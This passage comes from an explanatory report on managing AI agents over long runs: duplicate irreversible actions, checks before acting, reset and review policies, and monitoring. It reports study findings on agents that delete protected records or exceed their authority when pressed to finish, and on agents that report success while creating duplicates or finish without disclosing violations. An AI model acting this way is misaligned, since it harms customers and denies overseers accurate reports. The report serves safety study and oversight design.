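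Keys help only if the service supports them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran pairs of trials with and without a lost confirmation. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the trials in which the confirmation arrived, but repeated only 46.7% of those successes when it was lost. Simple retries created duplicates in 53% of trials. Keys reduced this only to 45%, because just three of the 12 workflows used services that recognised them; those three had no duplicates. A local journal of the agent's actions left the rate at 52%, because it couldn't show whether the service had carried out the last request. The models were much weaker than those in Li's main comparison, so the rates may not apply to stronger agents, but even with a better model, the journal wouldn't show whether the request had been carried out.

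Li and Sah and colleagues created the faults deliberately. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied failures that arose naturally when agents wrote code to control simulated apps. For example, a block of code could add an item to a shopping cart, create an address and then fail before placing the order. The agent would usually rewrite the block and run it again. In 30 of 143 such cases, the agent did harm after the failure. Adjusted for the sampling method, the rate is about 25% (95% interval 16% to 34%).

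Twenty of the 30 cases involved a repeated action. In four others, the agent deleted existing data, and in the remaining six it made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. The damage remained at the end of all 30 runs. Trofimov and Novikov caution that some of these errors might have happened without the earlier failure. But the ten cases without a repeated action show that a key alone isn't enough, since it doesn't block a wrong order that has a new key.

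### Which actions should wait for a check

An action needs a check beforehand if a rollback can't reverse it and a later correction would leave harm behind. The same kind of action can need a check in one setting but not in another. An agent that deletes a file in its working folder can restore it from a checkpoint, but deleting an email from an outside server may be permanent.

| Action | What remains after a rollback | What to do before the action |
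|---|---|---|
| Editing or deleting files in the working folder | Nothing, if a clean save exists | Save the folder |
| Renaming an account or changing a shared setting | The change, until someone reverses it | Check permission and record the old value |
| Making a payment or placing an order | The transaction, even if a refund follows | Check approval, amount and recipient, and attach a key |
| Sending a message or publishing a file | The disclosure | Check approval, content and recipients |
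| Deleting data on an outside service | The loss, unless there is a backup | Check approval and make a copy |

A later correction doesn't always cancel the original action. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer still paid twice. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) warns that a correct final state can hide an extra irreversible action. A reviewer should therefore check the action log as well as the result. The agent's own report isn't enough, because LIMBO's agents reported success in 90% of the episodes where they created a duplicate.

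Checking only the irreversible actions can require few checks. Suppose two steps in a 100-step run are irreversible and each has a 1% chance of breaking a rule, so the chance of at least one irreversible violation is about 2%. Checking both steps with a check that stops nine out of ten violations reduces this to about 0.2%. If an earlier, unnoticed violation has raised the hazard to 20% per step, the same two checks reduce the chance from 36% to about 4%.

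An agent should also stop before repeating an irreversible action whose outcome is unknown, unless it can reuse the original key. *RetryBench* (2026) counts an unjustified retry as an error even if it creates no duplicate, which is sensible because the agent took the risk either way. Asking a person can be safer than relying on an incomplete check. When LIMBO's services offered no way to look up an earlier action, the strongest models asked a human operator in 87% of episodes and created duplicates in 13%. When these models could look up the action but had no key to prevent a repeat, they usually relied on the lookup and created duplicates in about 30% of episodes.

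## What policy suits an agent whose hazard is unknown?

Checking irreversible actions beforehand makes sense whatever the shape of the hazard. The value of a reset depends on that shape, which most operators don't know when they have to choose a policy. They can still work out how each policy would perform under each possible shape.

### Four possible truths and four policies

The table gives the expected number of violations per run under four policies in the 100-step running example. The constant and escalating cases are the same as before. In the declining case, the hazard follows a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6, so it starts at about 6% per step and falls to 0.6%. In the last case, 63% of tasks have a 12.5% hazard at every step and the rest have none. In all four cases, 63% of runs have at least one violation. For now, we assume that the operator notices each violation immediately and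 that every reset works.

| What is true | No reset | Reset every 25 steps | Reset after each violation | Stop at the first violation for human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard is constant | 1.0 | 1.0, with 3 resets | 1.0, with 1 reset | 0.63 |
| Hazard escalates | 8.0 | 3.1, with 3 resets | 1.0, with 1 reset | 0.63 |
| Hazard declines with length | 1.0 | 1.7, with 3 resets | 1.2, with 1 reset | 0.63 |
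| Some tasks provoke violations | 7.9 | 7.9, with 3 resets | 7.9, with 8 resets | 0.63 |

Under constant hazard, a fresh agent is as risky as the old one, so both kinds of reset add overhead without reducing risk. Stopping reduces the count to 0.63 only because it ends the run, after 63 steps on average.

If the hazard escalates, resetting the context every 25 steps prevents most violations after the first, and resetting it after each violation prevents nearly all of them. Stopping prevents all of them but leaves as much work unfinished as it does under constant hazard.

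If the hazard declines, scheduled resets return the agent to its most dangerous period three times. Resetting after a violation does less harm, partly because many violations come early, when the hazard is still high. Stopping ends the run after about 56 steps on average.

On a provoking task, a fresh agent meets the same obstacle, so neither kind of reset helps. Stopping ends these runs after about 8 steps, and it is the only one of the four policies that lets a person remove the cause by supplying a missing approval or changing the task.

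A review may add little protection, though, if the reviewer simply trusts the agent. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave agents three tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. In one, the agent had to shrink a record store below a size limit, which required deleting records under a legal hold. Telling the agents to keep going until they had finished raised the share of runs with a violation from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models. Among the three open-weights models, the share was 68.8% with no user present, 65.3% when a scripted user expressed trust and told the agent to carry on, and 41.7% when the user asked for the basis of each action.

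Each reset counts as half a violation, so the eight useless resets in the bottom row add 4 to the total and make that cell the worst in the table. The operator can avoid this by resetting after the first violation and calling a person after the second. Runs then average 0.9 violations under constant or escalating hazard, 1.0 under declining hazard and 1.3 with provoking tasks. A person has to step in on 26% of runs under constant or escalating hazard, 34% under declining hazard and 63% with provoking tasks.

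### Why a reset after a violation is cheap insurance

Resetting after each violation adds no work while the run stays clean. In the running example, the operator resets about once per 100 steps. If the hazard escalates, resetting prevents about 7 violations, and if the hazard is constant, it wastes effort equivalent to half a violation. The policy is therefore worthwhile once the probability of escalation exceeds 0.5/7, or about 7%.

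The threshold depends on the alternative to escalation. If the alternative is a declining hazard, resets also cause a few violations, and the threshold rises to between 11% and 12%. If the alternative is a task that provokes violations, eight wasted resets raise the threshold to about 38%. Allowing only one reset per run brings it back down to about 6%, because that reset still prevents about 5 violations under escalation.

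An operator can reasonably put the chance of *some* escalation above 7%, given the error-injection experiments. But the calculation also assumes that escalation is large and lasting, and here the evidence is much weaker. This table shows the threshold for one reset with 50 steps left:

| Situation | Violations prevented if the hazard escalates | Probability of escalation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 7.5 | 7% |
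| Half of resets fail | 3.8 | 13% |
| Escalated hazard is 5%, not 20% | 1.6 | 32% |
| Five alarms in six are false | 1.3 | 40% |
| Agent recovers by itself with a 25% chance per step | 0.7 | 68% |
| Influence fades as fast as in Lee's tool-call data | 0.3 | Never worthwhile |

The insurance is therefore cheap mainly against a severe and persistent escalated state.

### What makes the insurance fail

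Poor detection can leave the operator unprotected. If a detector missed every violation in 69% of runs, the average under escalation would be 5.8, compared with 1.0 with perfect detection. The 69% is only illustrative, but it matches the share of failed runs in which Wang and colleagues found that nothing flagged a deviation. They judged that an independent checker reading the evidence the agents had ignored could have addressed 74% of the errors, and that a task contract, which fixes the goal and permissions at the start, could have addressed 67%. They did not rerun the agents to test either control.

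Agents' own reports are a poor trigger because agents in *Unfinished-Bench* often finished without disclosing their violations. The benchmark checks the tool logs and the server's final state to see whether a protected item has changed. Operators can use the same kind of check whenever a program can identify the protected items in advance.

High carry-over reduces the benefit of a reset more directly. With 50 steps left, a reset with a penalty equal to half a violation can't be worthwhile if more than 93% of resets leave the agent escalated, even when escalation is certain.

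A reset that loses a rule can do more harm than good. *The Missing Boundary* found that agents whose context omitted the limits on their authority exceeded them in 55% of runs in the main experiment when they had a tool for doing so, and never when they had no such tool. This suggests that an operator who is unsure of a handoff note can add a safeguard by withdrawing the relevant permission until someone has checked the note.

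Where the note puts a rule may affect whether the agent follows it. *Unfinished-Bench* compared a rule in an internal document with the same rule in the user's instructions. Under pressure to keep working, 12 models broke the document rule in 43.6% of runs and the user's rule in 8.5%. The agents had seldom missed the document rule, since in 98.3% of its violations it had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. This suggests that a fresh agent should receive the rules in its instructions rather than a pointer to a policy document. Violation rates for document rules ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% across models, so an operator shouldn't rely on a hazard measured on another agent.

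No reset policy helps if the first violation causes irreversible harm. The operator then needs a check before the action.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

An operator can measure how resets affect a particular agent's violation rate. After each detected violation, software randomly continues or resets the run, and the operator compares the violation rates that follow. The first violation in each run gives the cleanest comparison, because no earlier assignment can have affected the run. The trial belongs in a test environment, since half of the runs will continue after a violation.

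Ordinary logs can't replace the random assignment, because they mix the effect of a violation with the effect of the task. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this problem with two coding tasks, one solved in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. A predictor given only the task each run attempted ranks a failed run as riskier than a successful one 90% of the time. Randomising separately within each task keeps the two groups comparable.

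If the true rates are 20% per step after continuing and 1% after a reset, about 40 steps per group give an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. The calculation assumes that steps are independent, but steps within a run resemble each other. With *m* steps from each run and a correlation *r* between them, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r

At ten steps per run and *r* = 0.3, this is 3.7, so each group needs about 150 steps from 15 runs.

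A simpler method is to record only whether the agent in each run commits another violation within the next ten steps. The expected rates are 89% after continuing and 10% after a reset, and eight runs per group give about a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The operator would need to start about 27 runs to get 16 with a violation early enough to leave ten more steps. If the escalated hazard were only 5%, the experiment would need 30 to 40 runs per group.

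The operator should settle the analysis before collecting data, as *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* did for its confirmatory tests. That paper also kept each episode in its assigned group even when the intended treatment had not taken place. Likewise, a run assigned to the reset group should stay in it even if the software failed to clear the context. Dropping such runs would make the policy look better than it would be in use.

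Operators should also fix the rule for adopting resets in advance. Jain and Vedam required their context-reset trial to show a gain of at least five percentage points or two rescued runs, with a cost increase of at most 20%. The reset met neither condition. For violations, an operator might require one prevented violation for every two resets.

| Rate after continuing | Rate after a reset | Likely explanation | Response |
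|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | The history raised the hazard and the reset removed its influence | Reset after each violation |
| 20% | 20% | The task provokes violations, or the note or files carry the influence over | Run a fresh agent on a clean copy of the task |
| 1% | 1% | Violations don't raise the hazard | Don't reset |
| 1% | 20% | The reset lost a rule or a useful warning, or the hazard is highest at the start | Repair the note and test again, or stop resetting |

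In the second case, if a fresh agent breaks rules at a 20% rate from its first step, the cause is probably the task. If the rate is near 1%, the cause is probably the note or the files. Rates such as 20% after continuing and 10% after a reset would suggest a mixture of causes, and the operator could still adopt resets if they prevent enough violations to outweigh their drawbacks.

A reset usually restates the rules, so any benefit may come from the reminder rather than the cleared context. To test this, a third group could keep its full history and receive the same reminder. If that group did as well as the reset group, the benefit would come from the reminder, and the operator could keep the context. A favourable result would also apply only to the model and tasks tested. Jain and Vedam recommend testing a second model or code repository to see whether a result transfers, because more attempts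 at the same tasks can't show this.

### A policy for a 500-step job

An agent has to move a company's customer records to a new system in about 500 steps. Ten are irreversible, such as emails to customers and deletions on the old server. Violations on the other steps would be minor, such as editing a file outside the assigned folder. Until the first violation, the hazard is 1% per step. The operator thinks there is a 20% chance that the hazard jumps to 20% after a violation, and considers a reset half as bad as a violation.

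| Part of the policy | Rule |
|---|---|
| Run-length budget | At most 100 steps between reviews |
| Reset | After the first violation since the last review, if at least 15 steps remain before the next one |
| Review | At the end of each 100-step budget, after a second violation, and whenever a check blocks an irreversible action |
| Checkpoints | Every 10 steps, and immediately before and after each irreversible action |
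| Check before acting | At all ten irreversible steps |

The 100-step budget allows about one expected violation between reviews, as long as resets work. Each review starts a fresh context and a new budget, so a reset can prevent violations only until the next review. At a 20% chance of escalation, a reset is worthwhile only if at least 15 steps remain before that review. If fewer remain, the operator holds the review early.

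Software copies the rules into the fresh agent's instructions at every reset and review. The instructions also say that the agent may stop before finishing and report an obstacle. At a review, a person reads the action log, asks for the basis of consequential actions and checks whether the task can be finished within the rules.

With immediate detection and working resets, the job averages about 5 violations and 5 or 6 reviews, whether the hazard is constant or escalating. With no resets or reviews, it would average 81 violations under escalating hazard. If the detector is always five steps late, the job averages 9 or 10 violations. If the detector misses everything, the fresh context at each review still limits the total to about 40 violations.

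An extra reset halfway between reviews would reduce that 40 to 25, but over the job these resets would be as bad as 2.5 violations. They are worthwhile only if the chance that both the hazard escalates and the detector is useless exceeds 17%. Since the operator puts escalation at 20%, the detector would have to be at least 85% likely to be useless, so the policy omits scheduled resets. If the task has a 12.5% hazard at every step, the second violation comes after about 16 steps on average, and a person sees the problem early.

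The checks before irreversible steps separately reduce the chance of an irreversible violation. If each check stops nine violations in ten, the chance of at least one across the ten steps falls from 10% to 1%. If the agent is in an undetected escalated state for all ten steps, the chance falls only from 89% to 18%, which is another reason to detect minor violations.

The checkpoint interval comes from Young's formula, assuming that a save takes a tenth as long as a step and that crashes come 500 steps apart on average. The operator keeps every save until the final review, because a fault may go unnoticed for hundreds of steps.

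This policy would be wrong for an operator who could accept only a 1% chance of any violation. The clean hazard would be 500 times too high for that target, and no reset schedule could make up for that.

### How operators limit long runs in practice

Most deployed agents in the best available survey had much shorter budgets. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and analysed 86 systems in use or in pilot trials. Of the 60 who answered the question about run length, 68% reported at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% reported fewer than five.

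In the running example, a ten-step limit works well under either constant or escalating hazard. If every intervention returned the agent to the clean state, a 500-step job with no detector would average 5 violations under constant hazard and about 9 under escalating hazard. That is close to the result of the worked policy with a five-step detection delay, but it takes 50 interventions instead of five or six.

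The developers probably didn't choose their limits this way. In interviews, they gave the complexity of the problem, unpredictable planning and response time as reasons for limiting steps. They also restricted what agents could damage. For example, one team's agents wrote bug reports for engineers and could not change the live system.

Pan and colleagues collected the survey answers between July and October 2025, mostly through events and their professional networks, so the shares are neither current nor representative. Supervision has probably loosened since. Lee and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that new users use fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. The same figures show that the longest stretches of autonomous work nearly doubled in three months.

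OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company changed its handling of long runs after problems with an internal model. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations from the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, because it had found that its models became worse at this as runs grew longer. It added a monitor that checks the whole run as it develops, whereas many earlier controls checked single actions. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect the actions taken and let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then restored limited access.

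The training addresses a hazard that rises with run length, and the monitor corresponds to stopping for human review. When OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier situations, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be of low severity but published no rates. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less often. That tuning matters for safety as well as convenience, because users who see many false alarms may stop asking questions. In tests by Lee and colleagues, agents broke rules more often when users asked nothing than when a user questioned each action.
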